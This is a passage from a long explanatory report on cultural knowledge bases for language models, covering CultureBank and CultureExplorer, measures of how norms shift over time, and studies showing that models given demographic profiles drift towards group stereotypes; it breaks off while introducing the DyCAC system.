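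Two native evaluators per country checked samples of the links and judged 71–97% of them correct, but fewer were specific to the country. For China, 81% of the English links and 59% of the Chinese ones were culturally specific. For Egypt, the figures were 57% in English and 13% in Arabic, and for Indonesia they were about 40% in both languages.

The researchers gave this material to 12 small models as they answered multiple-choice questions about Indonesian and Arab culture. With English prompts, the material raised the average score on the Indonesian test by 0.7 to 1.2 points. On the Arab test, three of the four kinds of material lowered the average, and the fourth raised it by 0.4 points. Results for individual models varied much more, as the table for the Arab test shows. Guessing would score about 33%.

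| Model | Unaided | With material from the graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 49.3 | 46.5–59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (instruction-tuned) | 48.7 | 47.8–50.8 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 57.3 | 42.9–49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | 49.3 | 37.0–40.1 |

Instruction-tuned models are trained to follow requests, so they are closer than base models to what people use in chatbots. Two of the three lost 8 to 14 points. Three of the graph's four builders belong to MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. Its article *AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026) describes this result more mildly, saying that larger instruction-tuned models gained less in some cases. It also stresses that the graph is a research prototype and not a finished cultural database.

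Coverage may explain part of the loss. The Arab test covers 13 countries, but Egypt is the only Arab country in the graph, so questions about the others could at best retrieve Egyptian practices. Adding single statements from Mango, an earlier collection, also lowered the same two models' scores, which suggests that small models perform worse with extra text in the prompt.

The chains did better in stories. Two people per country rated English stories about China, Indonesia and Egypt from 1 to 10. Adding one chain improved cultural relevance in all nine combinations of model and country. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score for Egypt rose from 6.3 to 8.7, compared with 7.0 when the prompt contained five statements from Mango. Apparently, a sequence of actions gives a story a subject in a way that a list of facts does not. This evidence is weaker than that from the study with 90 raters. The gains were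 also less consistent in the local languages, and in Arabic cultural relevance did not improve for two of the three models.

### Asking local people what models miss

Ziems and colleagues built CultureExplorer, the tool for their method of joint collection, to gather knowledge that models lack and that a graph drawn from GPT-4o therefore cannot supply. A language model generates questions on a topic, along with possible answers, and marks the answers that are uncertain. A member of the group can rewrite, delete or add anything, and the model uses these changes to generate its next questions. In one example, a Muslim woman from Java changes a question about Christmas gifts in Indonesian culture to one about gifts for Idul Fitri in Javanese culture. In the training video for contributors, the model generates the answer that Indonesians politely refuse a gift once or twice, and the narrator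 limits this to Chinese Indonesians.

Nineteen Indonesians and nine Nigerians, all freelancers hired online, wrote about 1,100 answers in this way. The researchers then asked models the same questions and kept asking for more examples until each had given 100. DeepSeek R1, the strongest model tested, produced 85% of the Indonesians' answers and 82% of the Nigerians'. It had produced 91% and 92% of the answers the same people gave to fixed questions.

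Web search did not help with this material. When GPT-4o could search, its score fell from 69.7% to 54.8% on the Nigerian answers and from 65.9% to 61.9% on the Indonesian ones, though the second drop was not significant. Ziems and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is hard to find online. Some of it surely is, but missing pages wouldn't explain why the scores fell. The drop suggests that searching also made the model worse at producing long, varied lists.

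Ziems and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on the collected answers and on people's preferences between model-written answers. The table shows accuracy before and after both kinds of training.

| Test | Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B | GPT-4o with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEnD, Nigeria | 16,400 | 56.0 → 62.5 | 64.9 → 65.5 | 76.8 |
| BLEnD, Indonesia | 18,500 | 66.5 → 73.6 | 79.8 → 78.7 | 91.3 |
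| CulturalBench, Nigeria | 22 | 50.0 → 63.6 | 68.2 → 72.7 | 95.5 |
| CulturalBench, Indonesia | 26 | 46.2 → 65.4 | 69.2 → 73.1 | 84.6 |

The largest gain in the paper's abstract, 19.2 points, is Llama's improvement on the Indonesian part of CulturalBench, from 12 to 17 correct answers out of 26. Training on the answers to fixed questions produced the same final score. The gains on BLEnD are much better evidence because that test is much larger, although its questions come from only 500 templates and so are not fully independent. On BLEnD, training on CultureExplorer's data beat training on the answers to fixed questions by 3.2 points for Nigeria and 0.4 for Indonesia. Because Llama was a base model, part of its improvement may come from practice at answering questions.

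### Whether strong models still gain

Qwen started about 9 to 23 points ahead of Llama on these tests, and its scores did not improve significantly on any of them. Elsewhere, too, models with more knowledge to begin with tend to gain less from stored cultural knowledge. The fine-tuning and retrieval experiments all used models that were small or are now old, so their gains are a poor guide to how much a leading model of late 2026 would gain from the same records.

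Such a model probably gains little from most of CultureBank, such as the entry on mobile payment in China, but it may still lack local knowledge of the kind CultureExplorer collects. Ziems and colleagues made a deliberately optimistic estimate of how much GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model from 2025, would miss. They assumed that it would give every correct answer that GPT-4o gave, then gave it hints on 50 questions where GPT-4o had missed an answer. They still estimated that it would miss 10% of the Indonesian answers and 16% of the Nigerian ones.

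Increasing model size alone may not close the gap. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* describes a 2026 study of how well eight models reproduce similarities and differences between 170 countries in areas such as food, religion and holidays. Newer instruction-tuned models did better than older ones, but larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

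If a strong model can already search the web, a stored collection is most likely to help with customs that members of a group know but nobody has written down. A developer can check this by asking the model the same questions four ways: unaided, with web search, with the stored records, and with an unrelated passage about the same country. The last condition tests for the effect seen in the Ethiopian football question, where a general text was enough to steer the model to the right answer. Members of the group should also rate the model's open-ended advice, because higher multiple-choice accuracy may make no difference to the people who read the answers.

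## Checking whether the record keeps up with changing norms

A descriptor can be accurate when someone adds it to a collection and wrong a few years later. Shi and colleagues partly accounted for this by keeping the year of every comment in a cluster, so each CultureBank descriptor comes with a range of years. They also urged builders of future knowledge bases to record time, and included a first analysis of trends in an appendix.

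The analysis uses the Reddit descriptors, which draw on comments from 2005 to 2022. The team searched for keywords such as "international student" and counted the related comments from each year. Comments about studying abroad, LGBTQ+ rights and cashless payment became more frequent, while comments about DVDs became less frequent. The team concludes from the increase in comments about studying abroad that more people are doing so.

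The count is weak evidence for that, since Reddit grew so much over the period that many topics would show a rise. Dividing each year's count by the total number of comments collected for that year would correct for the growth, but it would still measure how much people talk about a habit, not how many have it. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did with Pittsburgh's dialect.

### What a range of years leaves out

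Knowing whether commenters' agreement changed would be more useful, but CultureBank doesn't show this because the agreement level is a single average over all the years. For example, some of the Reddit comments describe a Dutch shift towards cashless payment. A hypothetical descriptor, that Dutch people pay by card even for small purchases, could be based on 40 comments from 2010 to 2021. Three quite different histories would produce the same record.

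| History | Agree, 2010–2015 | Agree, 2016–2021 | Stored agreement level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion stays divided | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.5 |
| Card payment spreads | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0.5 |
| Card payment declines | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.5 |

A visitor who carries only cash needs to know which of these is true. The record's text may also mislead, because the summarising model keeps only the dominant opinion. If 30 of the 40 comments predate the change, the text will describe the old habit even though its date range ends in 2021.

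A builder can partly track changing norms by storing how many comments agree and disagree with a record each year. But most clusters of comments are too small to show a trend. A builder needs about 80 independent comments from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 80% to 60%, and few of CultureBank's descriptors have more than 50 in total. For most records, yearly counts would show how old the evidence is but not whether the practice is spreading.

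### What an update costs

Extraction takes the most computing time. It occupied 32 GPUs (the processors that run such models) for four days on the TikTok data and five on the Reddit sample, or about 3,100 and 3,800 GPU-hours. Of the other automatic steps, clustering took two hours on one GPU and summarising took 13 hours on four. If a rented GPU costs two dollars an hour, extraction from TikTok would cost about $6,000, which a laboratory can afford more easily than a community group.

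An update doesn't have to repeat all of this, because the extractor reads one comment at a time. A builder who has kept the extracted statements only has to process the new comments. Shi and colleagues extracted from 400,000 TikTok comments covering a little over four years. At the same speed, an average year's worth would take the 32 GPUs less than a day. But people would still have to review the flagged descriptors for every update.

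Clustering everything again also makes the old and new editions hard to compare. New statements can split or merge existing clusters, so a descriptor in the new edition may have no exact counterpart in the old one. To measure change, a builder should keep the old clusters fixed, assign new statements to them where they fit, and create new clusters only for the rest.

### Measuring how far a norm has moved

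Survey researchers track change by asking a new sample of the population the same question every few years. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) used two such programmes, the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, to test whether language models keep up. It took 408 questions with answers on an ordered scale, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and compared an older survey with a newer one for each country. This gave 10,360 pairs from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022.

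Each half of a pair is a response distribution, the percentage of the population choosing each answer. The normalised Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It can be pictured as the average distance that people would have to move along the scale to turn the old distribution into the new one, as a fraction of the scale's length. For *K* equally spaced answers, the formula is

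*W* = (|*F*₁(1) − *F*₂(1)| + ... + |*F*₁(*K* − 1) − *F*₂(*K* − 1)|) / (*K* − 1)

where *F*(*j*) is the cumulative share, meaning the share of people who chose answer *j* or any answer before it. One of the questions asked people in Bangladesh whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country.

| Answer | 1996 (%) | 2018 (%) | Cumulative, 1996 | Cumulative, 2018 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
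| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 75.6 percentage points. Dividing by three, the number of steps on the scale, gives 25.2 points, so *W* is about 0.25.

Saha and colleagues call a pair stable if the distance is 0.03 or less, because two random samples of 500 people from an unchanged population can easily differ by that much. They call a shift of 0.10 or more strong and one of 0.20 or more very strong. By these definitions, about three-quarters of the pairs shifted, and 390 of them, including the Bangladeshi one, shifted very strongly.

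The same measure works for a cultural knowledge base. With only two possible answers, *W* is the difference between the two shares in agreement, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a distance of 0.2.

### Why the commonest answer is a poor guide

In Bangladesh, "very bad" was the most common answer about army rule in both 1996 and 2018. A descriptor recording that view would have seemed equally correct in both years, even though the share who called army rule good had risen from 7% to 39%. This pattern is typical, since 68.2% of the shifted pairs kept the same most common answer.

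The most common answer can also change even when opinion barely moves. Between 1987 and 1992, the most common American answer about conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs went from "not very strong" to "strong", but the distance was only 0.024. The most common answer changed in 8.5% of the stable pairs.

CultureBank's direct test has the same weakness, because it turns any agreement level above 0.5 into a "yes". A custom that 95% of commenters affirmed in 2010 and 55% affirm now would keep its "yes" label. A builder should therefore review a record when the share of people who agree has changed substantially, even if the majority view is the same.

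Saha and colleagues acknowledge that these figures, which come from questions about attitudes, do not cover everyday customs. But everyday rules change too. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms for ordinary behaviour in familiar situations. Norms had become more permissive overall than in data from twenty years earlier, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Updating a collection on the assumption that all norms steadily loosen would therefore make it wrong about such behaviour.

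### How well language models follow change

A developer might rely on a model's own knowledge to avoid outdated records. To test how well models follow change, Saha and colleagues gave six models a country, a year, a question and its possible answers, and asked for the percentage of people who would choose each answer. For each model, they dropped the quarter of question–country combinations on which its knowledge seemed weakest. The table shows how often both predictions in a pair came within 0.10 of the survey results, and how the models handled very strong shifts.

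| Model | Both years accurate, stable pairs (%) | Both years accurate, very strong shifts (%) | Same prediction for both years, very strong shifts (%) | Median share of change predicted, very strong shifts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.1 | 11.5 | 17.4 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 13.7 | 28.3 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.3 | 19.5 | 10.3 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 54.3 | 10.4 | 28.2 | 30 |
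| Qwen3.8-Flash | 68.3 | 18.5 | 28.2 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.5 | 9.7 | 33.2 | 27 |

The last column leaves out pairs in which the two predictions were identical. This makes models that often gave the same prediction twice look better than they are, so the column is a poor way to rank models. GPT-5.4 has the lowest figure in that column but was the most accurate model overall.

In 80–87% of the shifted pairs, the predictions for both years were closer to the same survey. This figure exaggerates how little the models responded to time. If support for something rises from 40% to 50% and a model predicts 55% and then 65%, it has predicted the whole change, yet both predictions are closer to the newer survey. The size of the predicted change is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the starting point. When the models predicted any change, they typically predicted 38–50% of a strong shift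 and 26–40% of a very strong one.

The models predicted the direction of shifts better than their size. Saha and colleagues scored direction from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same), and the models' median scores were 0.84–0.92 for very strong shifts but only 0.21–0.50 for moderate ones. The models also predicted a noticeable change in 30–36% of the stable pairs, so multiplying every predicted change by two or three would not make the predictions accurate.

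Accuracy also varied by subject and region. For strong and very strong shifts, the models got the direction right in 94% of pairs about family, but in about half of those about democracy or social inequality. In the World Values Survey data, accuracy on stable pairs was about the same for Western countries as for the Middle East and North Africa. After large shifts, the models were accurate for both years in 35% of the Western pairs and in 16% of those from the Middle East and North Africa or from South and Southeast Asia. The question about army rule in Bangladesh involves both a subject and a region on which the models did worse.

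Naming the year in the prompt generally made little difference, improving 20–44% of predictions and worsening a similar share. It helped more with predictions for the older year when the shift had been very strong, bringing them closer to the survey by 0.03–0.05 on average. The models had to return only percentages, and they might have done better if they could first have reasoned about what had happened in the country between the two years.

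### Forty countries on a map of values

A second study, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), used newer models and a broader measure, the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map condenses answers to the World Values Survey into two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. The study placed 40 countries on the map, each surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023. The researchers asked four models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) to estimate the response distributions behind the map, ten times for each question, and plotted the averages.

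When the prompt named only the country, the models placed it fairly close to its latest surveyed position. Their average error was 0.15–0.24 units, while countries lie 0.40 units from the centre of the map on average. The models' placements often matched an earlier survey most closely, which put them between 4.5 years (Gemini) and 7.0 years (Claude) behind the latest one.

This lag is partly an artefact of how it is measured. No model could match a survey later than the latest, so every error counts as a lag. Picking one of each country's surveys at random would give an average lag of about 1.2 surveys, compared with 0.67–0.97 for the models. The models lean towards recent values, but less clearly than their average accuracy suggests. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models with three rounds of the same survey and found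 that they matched contemporary opinion best. The two findings are compatible, since the latest survey can fit best on average without being the best match for many individual countries.

The models again underestimated change. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, they predicted a median of 45% (Claude) to 68% (Qwen) of the actual movement. Daryani and colleagues also tested the timing of the predicted changes by shuffling each model's changes from one survey to the next and checking whether the match with the real path got worse. Gemini was the only model whose timing beat the shuffled version in every check. Qwen predicted the most movement, but its timing showed no sign of matching the real changes.

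Reversals were even harder for the models to reproduce. Six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe) had moved one way and then back. The researchers counted a reversal as reproduced if the model turned sharply at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance. This happened in four of the 24 combinations of country and model, two of them for Japan. For Zimbabwe, Claude turned at the right time but covered only 19% of the distance. Naming the year of the latest survey in the prompt brought the models no closer to that survey's results, although a large gain was unlikely because a prompt without a year already implies the present.

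Both studies tested models without a cultural knowledge base, so they don't show how far CultureBank's records lag behind current norms, or whether retrieving them would make answers more current. They do show that a developer can't fix outdated advice just by dropping the knowledge base, because the model's own information about a country is also partly out of date. That information is harder to inspect, because answers from the model's memory don't carry dates, while a reader can see that a descriptor's comments end in 2021.

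### Keeping the advice current

The easiest remedy is to include the date of the comments in the text the model reads. Shi and colleagues had a model rewrite descriptors as paragraphs, but their instructions did not ask for dates, and the examples they print contain none. A model that retrieves one of these paragraphs has no information about whether the comments behind it are two years old or fifteen.

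Research on general facts suggests that dates help only if the builder also organises the records. *Temporal Reasoning with Large Language Models Augmented by Evolving Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a network of linked facts that software keeps updating. This system beat earlier methods by up to 23.3% on questions involving time. In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025), models struggled when older and newer versions of a fact conflicted. So a builder shouldn't just retrieve separate 2012 and 2021 records on Dutch payments and leave the model to reconcile them. A single sentence saying that card payment was unusual in 2012 and normal by 2021 would be safer, provided the comments support it.

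Repeated collection brings in new evidence, but the method has to stay the same for the rounds to be comparable. If the builder switches to a better extraction model between rounds, some of the apparent change in customs will come from the switch. Running both extractors on the same few hundred comments would show how much. The commenters also change, since TikTok's users in 2023 were a different mix of people from those in 2019. A small panel that answers the same questions every year avoids most of this. With 100 randomly chosen members, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, which is precise enough to detect a large shift. Volunteers would be less representative, but they could still point out a custom that has disappeared.

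Large surveys are better for measuring how norms have changed than for tracking them as they change. ChronoCulture's data end in 2022, and the next round of the World Values Survey had not been published when the benchmark came out in October 2026.

Live search picks up a change fastest when the change is recorded in a dated source, such as a bus company's announcement that its drivers no longer accept cash. It is less reliable for gradual changes in manners or attitudes, because old travel advice stays online and newer pages copy it. Web search also made one model more prone to stereotypes in experiments by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues. Neither of the two studies of change reports giving its models web search, so how much search would help with shifting norms is still unknown.

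The best way to check a record depends on what it covers. Rwanda's main languages won't need checking every year. For payment methods, prices and legal rules, the software should search for a recent source before it answers. Customs such as tipping, gift-giving and how to address a boss change more slowly and seldom appear in official sources, so a yearly panel is worth the effort for these. If nobody has rechecked such a record for several years, the model can still use it, but the answer should include how old the information is.

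## Checking whether a group label fits the person

A descriptor can be accurate and up to date and still be wrong about the person using the chatbot. This doesn't matter for some questions, such as a traveller's question about tipping in Japan, where the answer depends on what people there expect and hardly at all on the traveller's own group. It matters when a model uses a label to guess what the user wants, believes or does. For example, a model might take a descriptor of what most Norwegian parents do and assume that a particular Norwegian parent saves sweets for Saturdays.

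Assuming that a user follows their group's custom is often a reasonable first guess. If 80% of Norwegian parents followed the custom and the model had no other information about the user, the guess would be right four times in five. But an agreement level is a share of commenters, which may be quite different from the share of parents who follow the custom. The user may also be atypical, since a Norwegian who asks a chatbot how to ration sweets may be asking because their family has no such custom. Anything the user has said about their own habits should outweigh the label. The guess is also safer when a mistake does little harm and the user can see and correct it, as with a suggested recipe, than in a funeral plan, where it is much riskier.

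Each added guess about a person also makes it less likely that all the guesses are right. Someone with an 80% chance of following each of ten customs has only an 11% chance of following all ten (0.8¹⁰) if the customs are independent. Real customs tend to go together, so the true figure would be higher, but a model that writes for a "typical" member who follows all of them may still be writing for a minority.

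### How much people in one country differ

Cross-cultural psychologists have measured how well a person's country predicts their values. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's framework, which scores cultures on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Depending on the dimension, 16–21% of the variation in scores lay between countries and the rest lay within them.

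To see what this means for a guess about one person, pick two countries at random and one person from each. If values follow a bell curve and a share *b* of the variation lies between countries, the person from the country with the higher average has the higher score with probability

1/2 + arctan(√(*b*/(1 − *b*)))/π

With *b* = 0.2 this is about 65%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The country's name helps, but not much.

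The pooled data are averages for whole samples, so the percentages are only a rough guide to individuals. Averaging hides differences between people, which makes countries look more important, while differences in the studies' methods and participants make them look less important. In Hofstede's survey, country explained 4.2% of the variation in individual answers, which would lower the 65% to 57%. Other groupings sometimes explained more of the variation than country did. Taras and colleagues found that occupation, in only seven categories, accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power.

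Fischer and Schwartz (2011) came to a similar view in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, using three data sets covering 67, 19 and 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter. Only conformity values seemed likely to reflect a culture that members of a country share. The same seems to hold for the everyday examples people give of a value, which mostly varied more within countries than between them, according to *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*.

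Most of CultureBank's descriptors concern customs, though, and Taras and colleagues acknowledge that country may be the best available proxy for customs. A builder therefore can't apply the 80% figure to every record and has to find out how much people differ on each custom. These differences may also change over time. *Worldwide divergence of values* reports that disagreement within countries seems to be growing in some and shrinking in others, with no general trend.

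### What models do with a demographic profile

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given a user's profile adapt to the person or to the group. It used 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and 55 of its questions, five from each of 11 subjects. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a profile (age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status), and after a conversation about careers or investments that gradually revealed the same facts.

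Accuracy is the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over the 1,000 people. The homogenisation rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to their group's centre than their own answers are. The centre is the group's median answer to each question. A made-up example with three questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 10, shows the calculation.

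| Question | Group's median | Person | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is competition harmful? | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Should the state provide more? | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Does hard work pay? | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The person's distance from the centre is √(2² + 0² + 4²), or about 4.5. The model's is √(0² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.4, so this person counts towards the rate. Another member of the group answering in the model's place would be nearer the centre than the person about half the time, so the human baseline is 50%.

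The table shows the results. The rates are averages over the six kinds of group, and the dialogue rates also average the two topics.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career / investment dialogue | Rate, profile (%) | Rate, dialogue (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3 | 43.8 |
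| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4 | 46.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2 | 71.7 |

Five of the seven models became more accurate when given a profile. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 0.584 to 0.613, but 80.8% of its answer sets were closer to the group's centre than the person's own answers were. Within groups, its answers varied only 55% as much as people's answers do. To check whether the real groups mattered, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the share of answer sets that were closer to the centre. For the five models that improved with a profile, this share was significantly higher with the true labels for all six attributes. Their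 answers therefore moved partly towards the particular group and not just towards middling answers in general, although the test doesn't show how much.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that such models replace the individual with a group prototype. This describes the output fairly, but the rate is a poor measure of what information a model has failed to use. A profile with six attributes doesn't show how someone differs from others who share them, so the guess with the smallest expected error lies near the group's centre. The rate would be close to 100% for a model that always gave the group's median answers and 0% for one that copied each person perfectly. But erratic answers can also produce a low rate, as they probably did for Llama-3.1-8B.

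After a dialogue, GPT-5.1's rate fell to 32.4%, but its accuracy also fell, to below its level with no information. Its answers moved away from the group's centre without getting closer to the person. The dialogues could hardly have brought them closer, because GPT-5 had written the users' side from the demographic profiles and invented any further personal detail. The model also had to tailor its answer to the user's situation when given a profile, but answer as if it were the user after a dialogue, and some of the drop may come from that change in instructions.

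Zhong and colleagues also tried 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Three of the four models tested moved significantly further from the group's centre than with a profile, but this again doesn't show whether the answers suited the people better. In another small experiment, the researchers added statements about the person's actual values to GPT-5.1's profile, and the rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suggest that the model treated these statements as further signs of group membership. They don't report accuracy for this condition, so it is unclear whether the statements helped.

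None of these groups is like CultureBank's "Italian American" or "Californian", and the closest to a cultural label is a continent. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested country names, using two small open models and 685 people from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey. When the prompt gave only gender, age and birth year, the simulated country averages were unrelated to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, but adding more about the person did not consistently help. Predictions for individuals within a country remained almost useless. Even the country averages were less accurate than a simple estimate from neighbouring countries' survey results alone.

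### Where the group still matters

Developers still have reason to consider groups. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared the answers of ten commercial models with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models received no information about the respondents. Each person got an alignment score from 0 to 1 for each model, based on how close their answers were to the model's usual ones.

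Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in these scores. For every model, country explained about as much as, or more than, 15 personal characteristics combined, including age, education, income and religion. The models agreed most with Swedes and least with Bulgarians. Wightman and colleagues then reweighted the samples to give every country a similar mix of people, and the differences between countries barely shrank. So Bulgaria's mix of people, as measured by these 15 characteristics, doesn't fully explain why the models agreed least with Bulgarians.

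These percentages describe agreement with a model, not values themselves, so they don't conflict with the 16–21% from the pooled studies. Two people with the same alignment score can disagree with the model about different things. For most models, country explained much less of the variation on 21 questions about abstract personal values than on the full set, which included subjects such as same-sex adoption and trust in the European Parliament. Country and personal characteristics together still left 57–72% of the variation unexplained.

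Language models seem to understate how much societies differ in their norms for everyday behaviour. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* used Eriksson and colleagues' survey of 90 societies, whose 150 scenarios combine 15 behaviours with 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each scenario's average rating in each society. The spread of their estimates across societies was only 43–49% of the real spread. Within a single society, the models rated the scenarios further apart than people did, so a general tendency towards middling ratings doesn't explain the result.

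The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey at only 0.23–0.33. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about cultural differences in behaviour that some consider vulgar. If so, the models, like a collection of culture-shock stories, lack information about differences that people rarely write about. Prompts in local languages helped somewhat, but no model reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

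The makeup of the survey sample probably doesn't explain the result. The survey used convenience samples, and about 70% of the participants were students, but GPT-5 did almost no better when asked about students specifically. Stretching the models' estimates to match the real spread wouldn't help either. When estimates correlate with the truth at 0.3, the spread that minimises squared error is 30% of the real one, so the models' estimates are already spread too widely for their accuracy. Improving them would take better information about each society, which a good cultural knowledge base could in principle supply.

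### Whether a group shares one set of answers

Before attaching a descriptor to a group, a builder can check whether its members share a common view at all. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, does this without assuming that anyone knows the right answers. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, use a version with these steps:

1. Many members of the group answer the same set of questions.
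2. The researcher calculates how strongly each pair of people agree across all the questions and puts the results in a table, the agreement matrix.
3. A standard technique, eigendecomposition, finds the single pattern that accounts for most of the agreement. The share it explains, the first eigenvalue divided by the sum of all of them, measures how strong the consensus is.
4. Each person gets a "competence" score for how closely they follow that pattern. The group's consensus answers are an average that gives more weight to people with high scores.

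Suppose four people's answers correlate with each other at 0.6. The first pattern then explains 70% of the variation and the next only 10%, which points to one shared view. Now suppose the four form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair and none between them. The first two patterns explain 45% each, so there are two views and no consensus. CultureBank's agreement level can't distinguish two such groups from people who disagree at random, because it covers one statement at a time. Few people comment on the same long list of customs, so CultureBank's comments couldn't support this analysis, and a builder would need a small survey.

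"Competence" here means how closely a person's answers match the main pattern. Someone who knows their own minority group's customs very well could score low, so a builder shouldn't use the score to throw out dissenting answers.

Pothugunta and Lalor applied the method to World Values Survey data from ten countries, five with little ethnic diversity and five with more. They asked ten models the same questions about each country, using six prompts per model, and analysed the 60 sets of answers as if they came from a population. The table shows four of the 12 subjects, with the less diverse countries first in each cell.

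| Subject | Questions on which the two consensus answers match (%) | Strength of consensus, models minus people (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corruption | 88 / 80 | +12 / +23 |
| Religious values | 80 / 100 | +18 / +17 |
| Science and technology | 48 / 36 | +15 / +20 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36 / 44 | −31 / −3 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the right consensus answer but agreed with each other more than people did. On science and technology, they also agreed more than people did, but usually on the wrong answer. On happiness, they agreed less than people did, especially for the less diverse countries.

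Some of the extra agreement is expected, because ten experts who describe a typical Peruvian should agree more than ten Peruvians who describe themselves, and because five of the ten models belong to the same family, Qwen. But it is an error to treat the 60 answer sets as a picture of how much Peruvians differ. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that prompts with country or demographic labels often miss both a country's position and the diversity of its answers. It instead builds personas from individuals' positions on several value dimensions.

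### Testing for two opposite errors

A model can erase differences between groups, so that everyone gets much the same advice, or differences within a group, so that every member gets the advice meant for a typical member. Fixing one problem can cause the other. Removing group labels to avoid stereotyping doesn't make a model neutral. When prompts in the everyday-norms study named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second closest.

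To test for the first error, a developer can ask the model the same questions about a dozen or more groups that have reliable survey data, then compare the spread of its estimates with the spread in the surveys. The developer also needs to check how well the estimates correlate with the survey values, because a model could get the spread right but put the groups in the wrong order.

The second error requires data on individuals. Asking for a response distribution shows whether the model expects members of a group to differ, but not whether it can adapt to one of them. For that, the developer needs people who have described some of their habits and separately answered other questions. If *D* is the average distance from the people's real answers, a simple score is

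1 − *D*(model)/*D*(group's centre)

A score of zero means the model does no better than someone who knows only the group's typical answers, and a negative score means it does worse. Unlike the homogenisation rate, this score doesn't reward erratic answers. For a fair comparison, the group's centre should come from people who are not in the test.

A tester can run a cheaper check without a survey. The tester writes a request in which a Norwegian parent says the children may have sweets every day and asks for ideas for a Tuesday treat, then changes "Norwegian" to "Chilean". Neither answer should recommend waiting until Saturday, because the parent already allows sweets every day. In a second pair of requests, the parent is moving to Norway or Chile and asks what families there do about sweets. These answers should differ if the two countries' customs differ.

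## Alternatives: adapting in conversation and designing for one use

A Norwegian parent who says the children may have sweets every day has given the model the information it needs. Most users reveal less about themselves, and a group label is a poor guide to what they leave out. To address this, researchers have proposed that a model update its picture of the user during the conversation, or that a developer build a system for one use and find out beforehand which cultural differences matter there.

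### DyCAC: a mixture of countries that changes with each turn

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, object that most earlier systems treat culture as a fixed attribute, although people draw on several cultures and change how they communicate from one situation to the next. Their own system, DyCAC, needs no training. It is a series of prompts to an ordinary language model, which goes through these steps whenever the other person says something:

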